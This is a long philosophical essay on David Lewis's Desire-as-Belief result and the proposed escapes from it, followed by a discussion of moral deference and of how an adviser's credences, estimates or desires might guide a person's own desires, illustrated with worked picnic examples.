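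The rule that a person's desire for A should equal the degree of goodness she expects A to have also fails. Together with the earlier steps, it implies that learning A can never change this expected degree, but learning A sometimes does. Suppose the picnic's goodness could be 0, 0.5 or 1, and that Nora thinks all six combinations of these grades with its going ahead or not are equally likely. She expects a goodness of 0.5. If she learns that the picnic goes ahead or would be good to degree 1, four combinations remain, and her expected goodness rises to (0 + 0.5 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.625. If she then learns that it goes ahead, her expected goodness falls back to 0.5. *Desire, belief and expectation* (Broome 1991) defends a different thesis about expected goodness, which is consistent with decision theory.

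### Beliefs about value after the proof

Lewis's theorem rules out matching each A with a single proposition whose credence equals the desire for A in every rational state of mind. The two can still be equal in some states, as they were for Nora until noon. Schwarz describes a man named Frederick who wants only to live in a world that is as it ought to be. His credence that A ought to be the case may equal his desire for A.

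It is also easy to find a proposition that fits one state of mind at a time. If Nora's desire for the picnic is 1/2, some proposition or other probably has a credence of 1/2, and after her next piece of news a different one can take over. Lewis thought that no anti-Humean should celebrate such an easy victory, since nothing would make the chosen proposition count as the claim that A is objectively good. (Hájek and Pettit think that some respectable theories of value do let the proposition vary.)

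The proof does not depend on the meaning of "good", so it applies equally if we replace "A is good" with "A is right" or "my older self would be glad of A".

People can still have credences about what is good, and the expert rule still applies to those credences. For all the theorem shows, Ann can be 80% confident that abortion is permissible, and she could learn from someone who has thought about it more carefully. But she cannot in general infer her desires from such a credence.

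Suppose Nora asks a friend who has been on many more picnics, and she trusts him enough to adopt his credence of 2/3 that this one would be good. Her credence that the picnic will be good if it goes ahead should still depend on his evidence: it should be 1/2 if his evidence is that the phone did not ring, and 1 if his evidence is that the organiser cancels bad picnics. To know how much to want the picnic to go ahead, she needs his credence that it will be good on the supposition that it goes ahead. Even that is enough only because she already valued a good picnic at 1 and a bad one at 0 before she asked him.

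## Which ways around Lewis's result succeed?

Lewis's proof equates desire with belief about the good. It also uses Invariance, a fixed meaning for "A is good", the evidential measure of desirability, and the assumption that a rational person could learn anything the proof has her learn. Philosophers have rejected each of these, and some have replaced the equation with a similar one. Several of these responses remove the contradiction, but not every response still lets Nora adopt a better judge's opinion of a picnic, as the original equation would have.

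### Does news lose its value once you have heard it?

Bradley and Stefánsson argue that Invariance conflicts with the very decision theory that Lewis used. Let T be a tautology, such as "the picnic is on or it is off". Jeffrey's averaging rule gives

V(T) = C(A) × V(A) + C(not-A) × V(not-A).

Jeffrey set V(T), the desirability of a tautology, at zero because a tautology is no news to anyone. As a person becomes certain of A, C(A) approaches 1 and C(not-A) approaches 0, so V(A) approaches V(T). Learning A therefore always brings its desirability to zero.

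Suppose again that Nora's friend calls off the picnic whenever the barometer falls. The news that the picnic is on has a desirability of 9, and the news that it is off has a desirability of 6, because she would then stay at home. Her credence that it is on is 2/3, so the average desirability is 8. Measured from that average, "on" is worth 1 and "off" is worth −2. Once she hears that the picnic is on, the average is 9, and the same news is worth 0.

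This fits the idea that desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that someone who is almost certain to survive the day won't be excited to learn that she will. Economists often measure desire by what people would give up to get something, and people don't give up much for something they know they already have.

However, Nora's utilities have not changed, and on their scale the picnic being on is still worth 9, as Invariance requires. Its value fell from 1 to 0 only because the zero point moved. Bradley and Stefánsson acknowledge that one could let the desirability of a tautology vary instead, but consider that a non-standard reading of Jeffrey. Anyone who adopts that reading, and takes V(A) to be how good she expects things to be if A is true, still has to deal with Lewis's proof.

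Moving the zero may also worry people who believe in objective value, because a person's opinion of how good something is would then depend on how likely she thinks it is. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that only the numbers change. They compare desirability to temperature, where the numbers represent an ordering of things from colder to warmer. Whatever Nora learns, she still ranks a dry picnic above a day at home, and a day at home above a wet picnic.

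### Keeping facts and values apart

Lewis thought his opponents were committed to Invariance, because a complete outcome already settles what is good. Bradley and Stefánsson object that such an outcome would have to include a claim about its own goodness. Someone can believe that it would be good if it rained tomorrow without believing anything about whether it would be good for rain to be good.

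Bradley and List avoid such claims by building each possibility out of a factual state and an evaluative state. The factual state might include a dry picnic, and the evaluative state the claim that dry picnics are good. In their model, only factual propositions can be good or bad. They also assume that the two states are independent, so a person's credence in any combination is her credence in the factual state multiplied by her credence in the evaluative state. Learning a fact therefore never changes her credence in a purely evaluative claim, and Desire-as-Belief can hold together with Invariance however many facts she learns. The news that the picnic "goes ahead or would be good" causes no trouble because it is not purely factual.

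The repaired thesis covers very little. Nora's desire for the picnic to go ahead depends on the weather, so reading the barometer should change it, but the reading cannot change her credence in a purely evaluative claim. Bradley and List therefore say that the least objectionable version of the thesis covers only complete factual descriptions, such as a picnic with the weather and every other detail specified.

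Independence also has the awkward consequence that people cannot learn about values from one another. An adviser's saying or writing something is a fact, so if Nora's credences about facts and values are independent, learning that fact cannot change her mind about what is good.

Bradley and List allow that facts and values can be correlated, and they think Invariance stops being plausible when they are. In their example, an athlete who is good at the high jump and poor at the 100 metres prefers a way of judging athletes that favours jumpers. If she learned that she was going to sprint well, she might prefer one that favours sprinters. But Lewis could accept this. The news would change how much she welcomes each way of judging. A complete outcome, however, specifies both her results and the way of judging them, and the example gives no reason to think that the value of any such outcome has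 changed.

### All-or-nothing goodness

Bradley and Stefánsson think that the simple thesis is false even without Invariance. Suppose you are sailing when two close friends fall overboard and are about to drown. You are almost certain that it would be good to save the first, and equally certain about the second. You also find it about twice as desirable to save both as to save one. Desire-as-Belief then requires your credence that it would be good to save both to be close to 2, but no credence can exceed 1.

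"Twice as desirable" has a definite meaning because the thesis assigns zero desirability to whatever is certainly bad. If losing both friends is certainly bad, then saving both is twice as desirable as saving one when you are indifferent between saving one for sure and an even chance of saving both or neither.

A defender could say that you ought to be less confident that saving one friend would be good. But with six friends in the water, this reply would allow you at most one-in-six confidence that saving any given friend would be good. She could also say that saving both is only slightly better than saving one. If your credences were 0.9 for one friend and 0.95 for both, saving both would be only about 5% more desirable. But someone who had already rescued one friend would risk a great deal to save the other.

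The argument refutes every version of the thesis on which goodness is all or nothing and desire equals the credence that something is good, whether one measures desire evidentially or causally. It doesn't affect versions with many grades of goodness.

### Expected goodness

Broome's thesis, Desire-as-Expectation, allows many grades. It says that a rational person desires A in proportion to how good she expects the world to be if A is true:

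V(A) = the sum, over all grades g, of g × C(the world is good to degree g | A).

Lewis's graded thesis used an agent's credence that *A* is good to degree g, whereas Broome's uses her credence, given *A*, that the whole world is good to degree g. Broome's thesis follows from Jeffrey's definition of desirability if one groups complete outcomes by their utility and calls each group a grade of goodness. The news that the picnic is on therefore still has a desirability of 9 for Nora, and the silent phone rightly leaves her desire for the picnic unchanged.

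Humeans and their opponents can both accept the equation. According to Broome, they disagree about what makes a world good. Humeans think that people's desires ultimately determine this, and anti-Humeans deny it. The equation therefore does little to settle their dispute. It also leaves out something that anti-Humeans care about. Williams notes that on Broome's version, only judgments about complete outcomes need to motivate anyone, whereas it is natural to want an account of how the belief that giving this money to charity is good can motivate someone.

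Lewis discussed a version with just two grades, which he called Desire by Necessity:

V(A) = C(G | A),

where G is the proposition that something objectively good happens. According to Campbell, Lewis found it comparatively simple and unproblematic and didn't try to refute it. But it implies that rational people with the same credences must have the same desires, all directed at the same G. Lewis was mainly interested in refuting opponents who could allow rational people to differ about what they ultimately value.

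Bradley and Stefánsson think that learning A changes V(A), but if the grades are fixed, the right-hand side of Broome's equation never changes when a person learns A. They therefore have to amend the equation, and they conclude that the grades themselves shift. In Nora's case, a dry picnic is 2 above the average before her friend confirms that the picnic is on and 1 above it afterwards, so it moves from the set of outcomes that are good to degree 2 into the set that are good to degree 1. If one measures desirability by Nora's fixed utilities, this amendment is unnecessary.

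In *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis*, Nissan-Rozen (2015) treats Lewis's thesis and Broome's as the same and proves that it and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases. A defender of the thesis must therefore give up at least one of the other conditions. The result doesn't show that the thesis by itself conflicts with decision theory, since Nora's numbers satisfy it in a nontrivial case. Bradley and Stefánsson cite the same paper for its discussion of what they call the Principal Moral Principle, after Lewis's principle about chance. Under this principle, the desirability of A should be g on the supposition that A is good to degree g. One needs a principle of this sort to get from Broome's grades for whole worlds to opinions about the goodness of particular things.

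Broome warned against another approach, which equates one's credence that the picnic is good to degree g with one's credence that the world is good to that degree, given that the picnic happens. This would require, for each degree of goodness, a proposition whose credence always equals that conditional credence. Lewis had proved in 1976 that no such proposition exists except in trivial cases.

### Conditional beliefs and conditional sentences

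Lewis was discussing sentences such as "if the picnic is on, it will be dry". Many philosophers had thought that one's credence in such a sentence should equal one's credence that it will be dry, given that the picnic is on. Suppose some proposition X has that credence in every rational state of mind. Nora's credence in X is now 0.9. It would be 1 if she learned that the day will be dry and 0 if she learned that it will be wet, since she thinks the picnic might go ahead in the rain. So her credence in X is 1 given a dry day and 0 given a wet one. But her credence in a dry day is 0.7, so her credence in X must now be 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, which contradicts the earlier value of 0.9.

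This matters for Campbell's escape. Unlike Bradley and Stefánsson, he accepts Invariance. His objection is to the assumption that A and "A is good" are separate propositions, as they were in Nora's table of four possibilities. Let H be the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains. It is trivially true that H would be good and trivially false that not-H would be, so Desire-as-Belief gives V(H) = 1 and V(not-H) = 0. By Jeffrey's averaging rule, V(T) is then C(H). When a person learns A, the same rule makes her desire for A equal to her credence in H given A. By Invariance, her desire for A was the same before she learned it. Therefore

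C(A is good) = V(A) = C(H | A).

On this approach, believing that A is good amounts to a belief conditional on A, which learning A cannot change. Lewis's argument about independence therefore does not apply.

But Campbell's result is the equation that Lewis's argument about conditionals rules out. If a dry day is the only good thing, H is "the day is dry", and "it is good that the picnic is on" would have to be the proposition X we just looked for. Campbell replies that this differs from the argument Lewis gave against the thesis, and that philosophers still dispute the results about conditionals. Both points are fair, but the argument about conditionals still counts against the thesis.

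Huw Price's version avoids the problem by not requiring any such proposition:

V(A) = C(A is good | A).

This is what Nora needed from her experienced friend, his credence that the picnic will be good given that it goes ahead. Lewis answered that Price's thesis is Desire by Necessity in another form. A complete outcome settles whether it is good, so on Price's thesis its desirability is either 1 or 0. If G is the set of outcomes with a desirability of 1, the averaging rule gives V(A) = C(G | A). Lewis called the result "a form of anti-Humeanism, sure enough, but not the right form".

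Campbell disagrees, because he thinks each person can have her own H. Two rational people with the same credences can then want different things, and there is no single objective good that everyone must desire. On this view, Nora can learn about her desires from an adviser's credence in his H only if his H is also hers.

Someone might also satisfy Desire-as-Belief in one state of mind, as Frederick did, the man who wants only what ought to be the case. But Schwarz, in *The deontic logic of Desire as Belief*, finds that Frederick must also believe that moral dilemmas are possible. Suppose he is equally likely to visit his mother, phone her or do neither, and things would be exactly as they ought to be if he visited or phoned. Given that he visits, his credence that things are as they ought to be is 1, so Desire-as-Belief requires him to be certain that he ought to visit. Given that he doesn't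 visit, that credence is 1/2, so he must also have a credence of 1/2 that he ought *not* to visit. He therefore thinks there is at least an even chance that he both ought to visit and ought not to, although all he is required to do is get in touch. Schwarz shows that adding a third, neutral level of value doesn't help.

### When "good" depends on who is speaking

The debate about conditionals also suggested a way out. Van Fraassen defended the equation for conditionals by letting the proposition a conditional expresses vary with the speaker's credences. Hájek and Pettit do the same for "good". They let "A is good" express different propositions in different states of mind, whereas the thesis Lewis refuted uses the same proposition in all of them. They call theirs an indexical thesis, after words like "I" and "now", whose reference depends on who uses them and when.

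When the phone stays silent, Nora's desire for the picnic to go ahead is still 1/2, so her credence in whatever "good" now expresses must also be 1/2. On the old meaning it was 2/3. It can fall to 1/2 only if half of the cases in which a good picnic is off stop counting as good, even though she has learned nothing that counts against those picnics.

Hájek and Pettit answer Lewis's complaint that such a victory is too easy by pointing to established theories on which evaluative words depend on the speaker's state of mind. Under the theory G. E. Moore called subjectivism, "this is good" means that the speaker approves of it. Some consequentialists think that the right act is the one with the best expected results by the agent's own credences, so what "right" picks out changes when those credences change. Hájek and Pettit don't defend any of these theories, and claim only that they are available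 to someone who wants to resist Lewis's proof.

Lewis's objection to the indexical view of conditionals applies here too. If what you assert depends on your state of mind, someone who says the opposite isn't contradicting you. When Nora calls the picnic good and her friend says it isn't, on this view she is reporting that she approves of it and he is reporting that he doesn't, so both may be right. Hájek and Pettit respond that people often assume their minds are similar. If two people with similar minds approve of different things, one has probably been misinformed or reasoned badly, so they still have something to discuss.

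This reply works best if the difference comes from information. Suppose Nora and her friend value the same things and each use "right" for what is best by their own credences. If he has seen the barometer and she hasn't, his verdict gives her a reason to change hers, because he is an expert about the weather. But if they differ about what a dry picnic is worth, she can be certain that his verdict is true in his sense and still have no reason to want the picnic more. To learn from him in that case, she needs to believe that she would approve of the same things if she had his experience.

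Hájek and Pettit's version of the indexical thesis also has only two levels of goodness, so Bradley and Stefánsson's example of the drowning friends counts against it. A version with degrees of goodness avoids this objection.

### Changing the decision theory

Oddie (2001), in *Hume, the BAD Paradox, and Value Realism*, argues that Lewis's paradox is a version of Newcomb's problem. If so, a causal account of desire might dissolve it. Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, prove a stronger version of one of Lewis's results, but also argue that his opponents can escape by adopting causal decision theory. As Williams explains their view, it is odd to separate how desirable an option is from how much it is worth choosing, because someone could then want A, all things considered, have the power to bring it about, and yet be rational in preventing it.

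Lewis's proof doesn't apply to causal utility, because it relies on Invariance, which causal utility doesn't obey. When Mary thought box A was equally likely to be full or empty, two-boxing had a causal utility of 6 for her. If she learns that she has taken both boxes, her credence that box A is full falls to 0.1, and the causal utility of two-boxing falls to 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.

Williams rebuilds Lewis's argument by replacing learning with supposing. Let C be a person's credences, and C* her credences on the supposition that A were true. Supposing A a second time changes nothing, so the causal utility of A is the same by C* as by C. The thesis then implies that her credence that A is good is also the same by both. What follows depends on how supposing works. In Lewis's own version of causal decision theory, if she is certain which causal situation she is in, the causal utility of A equals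 its evidential desirability, because she has no other situations to average over. Williams then uses Lewis's original steps to derive a contradiction for such people. The same argument works in a version based on chances, for someone who knows the chances.

The contradiction arises only if the causal situation leaves open whether A is good. If Nora thinks it is already settled whether the picnic *would* be good, and that her decision won't affect this, the causal version gives sensible results. After noon, her credence that the picnic would be good and the causal utility of making it go ahead are both 2/3. But if the situation settles only the chances, there may be no fact about how a cancelled picnic would have turned out.

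Williams finds one version of causal decision theory in which the thesis is always consistent. It relies on a theory of counterfactuals on which "if A were true, B would be true" is always either true or false, even when it is about how an untossed coin would have landed. "A is good" then means "if A were true, things would be good", and a person's desire for A is her credence in that counterfactual. Since supposing A twice is the same as supposing it once, supposing A doesn't change her credence in the counterfactual, and no contradiction follows.

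Williams thinks this version gives terrible advice. Suppose the devil offers you two sweets if you toss a fair coin a billion times, but you go to hell if every toss lands heads. If you refuse to play, you get one sweet. On some leading theories of counterfactuals, if you don't play, it is true that the coin would not have landed heads every time had you played. A decision theory based on such counterfactuals then gives hell no weight and recommends playing, although you know there is a chance of hell. One could blame the theory of counterfactuals and require one's credence in a counterfactual to match the chances, but Williams argues this leads to the same kind of impossibility result that Lewis proved for ordinary conditionals.

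The drowning friends example also refutes the two-level version of the causal thesis. Bradley and Stefánsson show that a causal version of Broome's equation follows from causal decision theory, just as the original follows from Jeffrey's decision theory. The causal version uses the credence that the world *would be* good to degree g if A were true.

### Limits on who is rational and what they can learn

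Byrne and Hájek also suggest that Lewis's opponents could say his refutation applies only to hyper-idealised agents, since real people don't have exact credences in every proposition or update them perfectly. But the thesis was about rational people, and Bradley and Stefánsson, drawing on earlier work by Oddie, note that an ideal person would seem to be someone whose desires match her beliefs about what is good. It would be strange if only imperfect people could achieve this. Ordinary people can also reach the contradiction, as Nora does when she notices that nobody has phoned.

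Williams prefers the related reply that a person can't learn some propositions without also learning something else. Perhaps people can't learn about facts without changing some of their opinions about what is good. On this view, rationality requires people's desires to match those opinions, so any way of updating that breaks the match is not rational. Wójtowicz and Wójtowicz (2024), in *A Misleading Triviality Argument in the Theory of Conditionals*, similarly argue that a later proof by Hájek relies on much too broad a notion of rational updating.

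This reply needs an account of what Nora should believe after noon, once she has ruled out that the picnic is cancelled and would have been no good. If she accepts Invariance, the thesis still requires that whether the picnic goes ahead be independent of whether it would be good. Because she has ruled out one combination, the two can be independent only if she becomes certain that the picnic is on or certain that it would be good, and the silent phone doesn't justify either certainty. Williams recognises that the main task is to say how people should update if not in the standard way.

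### What an adviser's evaluation is worth

Nora's friend has been on more picnics than she has. How much use she can make of his opinion depends on which escape she accepts:

| Escape | What it gives up | Can his evaluation guide her desires? |
|---|---|---|
| Measure desirability from a moving zero (Bradley and Stefánsson) | Invariance, though only on that scale | Yes, after adjusting for how likely each of them thinks the picnic is |
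| Keep facts and values independent (Bradley and List) | Learning about values from facts | No, because his verdict is itself a fact |
| Desire what has the highest expected goodness (Broome) | The direct link between "this is good" and wanting it | Yes, if he says how good he expects things to be if the picnic goes ahead, and they use the same grades |
| Treat "A is good" as a conditional belief (Campbell) | A separate proposition that A is good | Yes, if they mean the same thing by a good state of affairs |
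| Let "good" vary with the speaker (Hájek and Pettit) | A shared subject for evaluations | Only indirectly, because his verdict concerns a different proposition from hers |
| Use counterfactuals (Williams) | Giving known chances their proper weight | Yes, through his credence that things would be good if the picnic went ahead |
| Restrict what people can learn (Williams) | The standard rule that one may update on any proposition | Unclear until someone supplies a new rule for updating |

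## What would a rule for deferring about values say?

Nora's experienced friend could give her three numbers about a picnic, each of which suggests a rule for deferring to him: his credence that it would be good, his estimate of how good it would be, and the strength of his own desire for it.

- **The credence rule:** C(A is good | P(A is good) = x) = x. Nora adopts his credence that A is good.
- **The estimate rule:** E_C(G | E_P(G) ≥ t) ≥ t for every t, where G is how good A is. This is Total Trust applied to goodness.
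- **The desirability rule:** V(A | V_P(A) = x) = x, where V_P(A) is now the desirability of A for him. It has the same form as the conditional rule for later desires, with another person in place of the later self.

### Adopting his credence that something is good

The credence rule is the ordinary expert rule applied to a claim about value. Suppose Nora's friend is 90% confident that a walk by the river would be good and 60% confident that the picnic would be, and Nora adopts both credences. She still doesn't know which to want more, because that also depends on how good each would be. If a good walk is worth 2, a good picnic is worth 8, and a bad walk or picnic is worth nothing, she should expect 1.8 from the walk and 4.8 from the picnic. But the 2 and the 8 don't come from the rule. To get from her new beliefs to a desire, she also needs a principle connecting the two, such as Broome's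 thesis about expected goodness.

A person who already wants to do whatever is right only needs to find out which act that is. Enoch (2014), in *A defense of moral deference*, starts from something similar. He argues that, other things being equal, people ought to minimise the risk that they will do wrong. When another person is more likely to be right about a moral question, acting on that person's judgment lowers the risk, so deferring is permissible and can even be admirable or required.

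Suppose you must either keep a promise or break it to help someone, and exactly one of these is wrong. You get such questions right 70% of the time, your adviser gets them right 90% of the time, and your errors are independent. If you follow her, your risk of doing wrong falls from 30% to 10%. Her advice changes what you do only when she disagrees with you, and then the probability that she is right is

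(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 0.79.

If you act on your own judgment anyway, you accept a 79% risk of doing wrong.

### Hills and McGrath on moral deference

Enoch was defending moral deference against philosophers who find it suspect, including Alison Hills and Sarah McGrath. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Hills argued that normal adults have strong reasons not to trust moral testimony or defer to moral experts, although she allowed that there are probably situations in which they should defer. One of her reasons is that deference may not provide moral understanding, a grasp of why an act is right or wrong. An adviser can tell you that breaking the promise is wrong, but you may still not see why. According to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, both Hills and McGrath argued that deferring is incompatible with morally worthy action. A Kantian would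 agree, because someone who does the right thing simply because she was told to is not acting from duty.

Enoch agrees that moral deference is fishy. In *Moral Deference* he traces this to the emotions that accompany moral judgments. These are usually directed at the particular things that make an act wrong, such as the disappointment of someone to whom you broke a promise, but someone who defers may care only about avoiding whatever is wrong. Enoch adds that people feel the same unease about any opaque evidence in moral matters, not just testimony.

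Losing understanding by deferring gives you a reason to keep thinking, but hardly a reason to ignore good advice. The blog post *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) makes this point against Hills, arguing that testimony may give you only knowledge, but disregarding it won't help you understand the matter any better. *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (Howell 2014) also reconciles the two sides. Perhaps you should almost always defer when the answer would be hard to work out alone, even though it would have been better to know it without deferring.

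In *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, Knutzen thinks that keeping a moral belief solely on someone's word is more troubling than forming it that way. If you tell him that hunting arctic foxes to extinction is wrong, he may reasonably believe you, but something has gone wrong if your word is still his only reason twenty years later. He could, however, rely on your word about the foxes' mating habits forever. He proposes a presumption against moral deference that other reasons can outweigh.

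The credence rule cannot capture this difference because it concerns only credences, and a person who copies a credence of 0.9 has the same credence as someone who reaches 0.9 by thinking the question through. Hills's objection therefore does not refute the rule as a rule about credences, but it implies that a person who follows it may still need to think the moral question through.

McGrath raises a different difficulty, that of identifying the experts. In the promise example, the adviser's 90% was stipulated. As with Elga's Ann and Beth, it isn't clear what you could check her record against. If you can't tell who is more reliable, you can't use Enoch's duty to minimise risk to decide whom to follow.

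In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), McGrath also argues that the oddness of moral deference is a puzzle for moral realists, who think there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion. If there are such facts, and some are hard to discover, we would expect some people to know them better than others. Deferring to those people should be as normal as deferring to a geographer. Someone who thinks there are no moral facts can avoid the puzzle by saying there is nothing to defer about.

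Davia and Palmira offer realists and others an answer in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*. They argue that moral deference seems suspicious because it is like deferring to a peer, someone about as well placed to judge as you are, which is suspicious on any subject. In the promise example, if you and your adviser are each right 70% of the time, then when you disagree she has only an even chance of being right, so you gain nothing by deferring. This answer works only if people are roughly equal as moral judges. When one of them is clearly better, Enoch's argument applies again.

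### Adopting his estimate of how good it is

The estimate rule supplies the amounts that the credence rule left out. Suppose Nora thinks a dry picnic is equally likely to be worth 10 or 4, so her estimate is 7. With her credence of 0.7 in a dry day, she expects 0.7 × 7 = 4.9 from the picnic, so she stays at home, which is worth 6. If she first asks her friend, who knows what a dry picnic is worth, she will go if he says 10, expecting 7, and stay at home if he says 4, so she expects an average of 6.5. The worth of a dry picnic, like the weather, is a quantity that Nora doesn't know, so all the results about Total Trust, accuracy and letting an expert decide apply to it unchanged.

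Most of decision theory assumes that people know their own utilities. Suppose Nora knows that a dry picnic has a utility of 10 for her. Her estimate then stays at 10 whatever her friend announces. Under Total Trust, a person who is certain of something must also be certain that the expert is certain of it, so a friend she totally trusts would give the same number. If he says 8, he has either misjudged her tastes or described his own, and neither gives her a reason to change her estimate.

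To use the rule, Nora has to treat the worth of a picnic as something she can be wrong about. Her complete outcomes must specify how good a dry picnic is as well as whether the day is dry, and her utilities must follow that goodness. Someone who thinks her utilities just record her tastes will see no reason to do this.

### Adopting his desires

Under the desirability rule, Nora finds out how much her friend wants the picnic and wants it that much too. The rule doesn't require anyone to have opinions about goodness. But her friend's desire depends on both what he knows and what he values, and she may trust him about only one of these.

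Suppose Nora has two friends, Omar and Lucy, and the picnic has a desirability of 3 for both. Omar shares Nora's utilities, but he has seen the barometer fall and is only 30% confident that the day will be dry, so the picnic is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 to him. Lucy is 75% confident that the day will be dry but thinks a dry picnic is worth only 4, so the picnic is worth 0.75 × 4 = 3 to her. Nora should copy Omar's desire if she trusts his barometer. But if she trusts Lucy only about the weather, she should want the picnic more than before, because by her own utilities it is now worth 0.75 × 10 = 7.5.

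Even when two advisers agree, copying their desires can be a mistake. Suppose now that Omar loves sunshine and is 90% confident that the day will be dry, while Lucy loves walking in the rain and is 90% confident that it will be wet. Each values a picnic at 10 in the weather they like and 0 in the other, and a day at home at 6. The picnic's expected value is then 9 for both. Nora trusts them equally about the weather and the worth of picnics. If she averages their credences and their utilities separately, she thinks a dry day is 50% likely and a picnic is worth 5 in any weather, so she should stay at home, although both advisers would go.

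This conflict is an instance of a general result about groups, which Broome (1990) examines in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*. Suppose a group and its members all have preferences that fit expected utility theory, and the group prefers whatever every member prefers. In the usual versions of the theory, they must then all agree about probabilities. Broome shows that the proof needs much stronger assumptions in Jeffrey's version. Someone who combines the preferences of several advisers is in the same position as the group.

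Nora could try asking each friend only about outcomes, such as a dry picnic, and supply the probabilities herself. Broome also describes the objection that even a refreshing swim with friends is partly a gamble, because the swimmer might get cramp and drown. How much people want the swim therefore depends on how likely they think that is. In the mathematician Ethan Bolker's formal version of Jeffrey's theory, every proposition divides into more specific ones, so no proposition has a value independent of probabilities. Broome thinks complete possible worlds may be an exception, but nobody can ask a friend to evaluate those one at a time.

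### No common unit

Another problem appears when Nora is unsure whose values to follow. Suppose that her credence is 0.6 that Omar is the one to follow and 0.4 that Lucy is. Omar prefers the picnic to a day at home, and Lucy prefers the day at home. Nora weights their utilities by these credences:

| | Picnic | Day at home |
|---|---|---|
| Omar's utilities | 1 | 0 |
| Lucy's utilities | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted average | 0.6 | 0.4 |
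| Lucy's utilities, doubled | 0 | 2 |
| Weighted average after doubling | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Nora should go on the picnic according to the first average and stay at home according to the second, yet Lucy's preferences are the same in both cases. Utilities represent a person's preferences, including preferences between gambles, and doubling all of them changes none of those preferences. The choice of unit is arbitrary, like the choice between metres and feet, but multiplying Lucy's utilities by more than 1.5 reverses Nora's choice.

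The choice of zero is less troublesome. Adding 5 to both of Lucy's numbers raises both weighted averages by 2 and does not change their order. The choice of zero would matter only if Nora's credences in the two advisers depended on what she did.

One remedy is to give each adviser's best option 1 and their worst option 0, as in the first version of the table, but then adding an option can reverse the ranking of two others. Suppose someone offers Nora a concert ticket. Omar prefers the concert to a day at home ten times as strongly as he prefers the picnic to a day at home, and Lucy likes the concert exactly as much as the picnic. On Omar's new scale the picnic falls to 0.1. The weighted averages are now 0.6 for the concert, 0.4 for the day at home and 0.06 for the picnic. The day at home now ranks above the picnic, although neither Omar nor Lucy has changed their mind about either.

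The same problem affects "moral hedging", which *Rationality and Moral Risk* (Tarsney, 2017) defends in a moderate form. A person who hedges weighs each moral theory's reasons by their strength and by how likely the theory is, so she needs a common unit for the strength of reasons from different theories. Enoch's argument avoids the problem by comparing only the probabilities of doing wrong, but this works only when the possible wrongs are equally serious.

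Credences don't have this problem, because 0 and 1 mean the same for everyone. Nora can average two forecasts without asking what unit each forecaster uses. The estimate rule also avoids it if Omar and Lucy are estimating a single quantity on a shared scale, such as rainfall in millimetres. But if the only evidence about their values is what each of them prefers, no such scale exists.

### Different beliefs and values behind the same preferences

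Nora might hope to work out from Omar's preferences what he believes and what he values, so that she can defer to him on one and not the other. In Jeffrey's theory she usually can't. Bolker proved that the same preferences between propositions can come from many pairs of credences and desirabilities, even after one has fixed a zero and a unit for desirability. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, gives the equations. Let P and V_P be one pair that fits a person's preferences, with the desirability of a tautology set at zero. For any number k that keeps 1 + k × V_P(X) positive for every X, another pair fits them equally well:

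new credence in X = P(X) × (1 + k × V_P(X)),

new desirability of X = V_P(X) × (1 + k) / (1 + k × V_P(X)).

Suppose the day could turn out in three ways, and Omar's credences and desirabilities are those in the table. Taking k = 0.5 produces Lucy's:

| News | Omar's credence | Its desirability for Omar | Lucy's credence | Its desirability for Lucy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry picnic | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 1 |
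| Day at home | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wet picnic | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −3 |
| Dry picnic or day at home | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.875 | 0.43 |
| Picnic, dry or wet | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Day at home or wet picnic | 0.75 | −0.33 | 0.625 | −0.6 |

Omar and Lucy would rank these six pieces of news in the same order, and neither has a preference between the picnic and the day at home. Lucy thinks a wet picnic is half as likely as Omar does, but she minds it three times as much.

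The difference matters to anyone who wants to learn from them about the weather. If the picnic is on, Omar's credence that it will be dry is 0.5 and Lucy's is 0.75. By Nora's own utilities, the picnic is worth 5 at Omar's credence and 7.5 at Lucy's, so she should stay at home if she adopts his and go if she adopts hers.

Nora could tell her friends apart by offering them a gamble in which a fair coin decides whether a picnic is dry or wet. The gamble is worth 0 to Omar, the same as a day at home. To Lucy it is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, so she would rather stay at home. Other decision theories derive unique credences from preferences between such gambles. Broome points out that the gambles may be causally impossible, since no coin controls the weather. Joyce argues that these theories depend on highly implausible assumptions about the range of prospects a person has preferences about.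 Jeffrey's theory also gives unique credences when only a utility scale without upper or lower limits can represent a person's preferences, but Joyce thinks there are compelling reasons not to have such preferences.

Joyce's own solution is to treat beliefs as more than a by-product of preferences. In his example, a Buddhist who has extinguished all desire can still think some events are unlikely. If a person's ranking of propositions by confidence is rich enough, a theorem by the mathematician C. Villegas yields a single probability function. Nora can therefore ask her friends whether a dry picnic is likelier than a wet one. Omar will say they are equally likely and Lucy will say the dry one is likelier, which Nora couldn't learn by watching what they choose.

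### Moral facts and facts about attitudes

On the usual reading of "good", the credence rule and the estimate rule both need moral or other evaluative facts, because an expert is someone whose opinions one expects to be closer to the truth. Enoch's argument needs such facts too, since nobody can risk doing wrong unless acts can be wrong.

A rule for deferring about values needs some claims about goodness to be true, not just meaningful. Bradley and Stefánsson observe that all claims of the form "A is good" might be false, as "the present king of France is bald" is on Bertrand Russell's analysis. If they were all false, Lewis's simple thesis would imply that a rational person who knew the truth about value should desire nothing. Under the credence rule, an adviser who knew they were false would have a credence of 0 that any given picnic was good, and so would anyone who deferred to him.

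Both rules can also be read as requiring only facts about attitudes. "The picnic is good to degree 8" can mean that it would satisfy Nora's considered desires to degree 8. On this reading, her friend is an expert on Nora, and he can be right about her even if there are no moral facts. If Nora does not fully know her considered desires, she can be uncertain about them, so the estimate rule can apply. Enoch's argument would need the same change, with "wrong" replaced by something like "what I would condemn if I thought about it properly".

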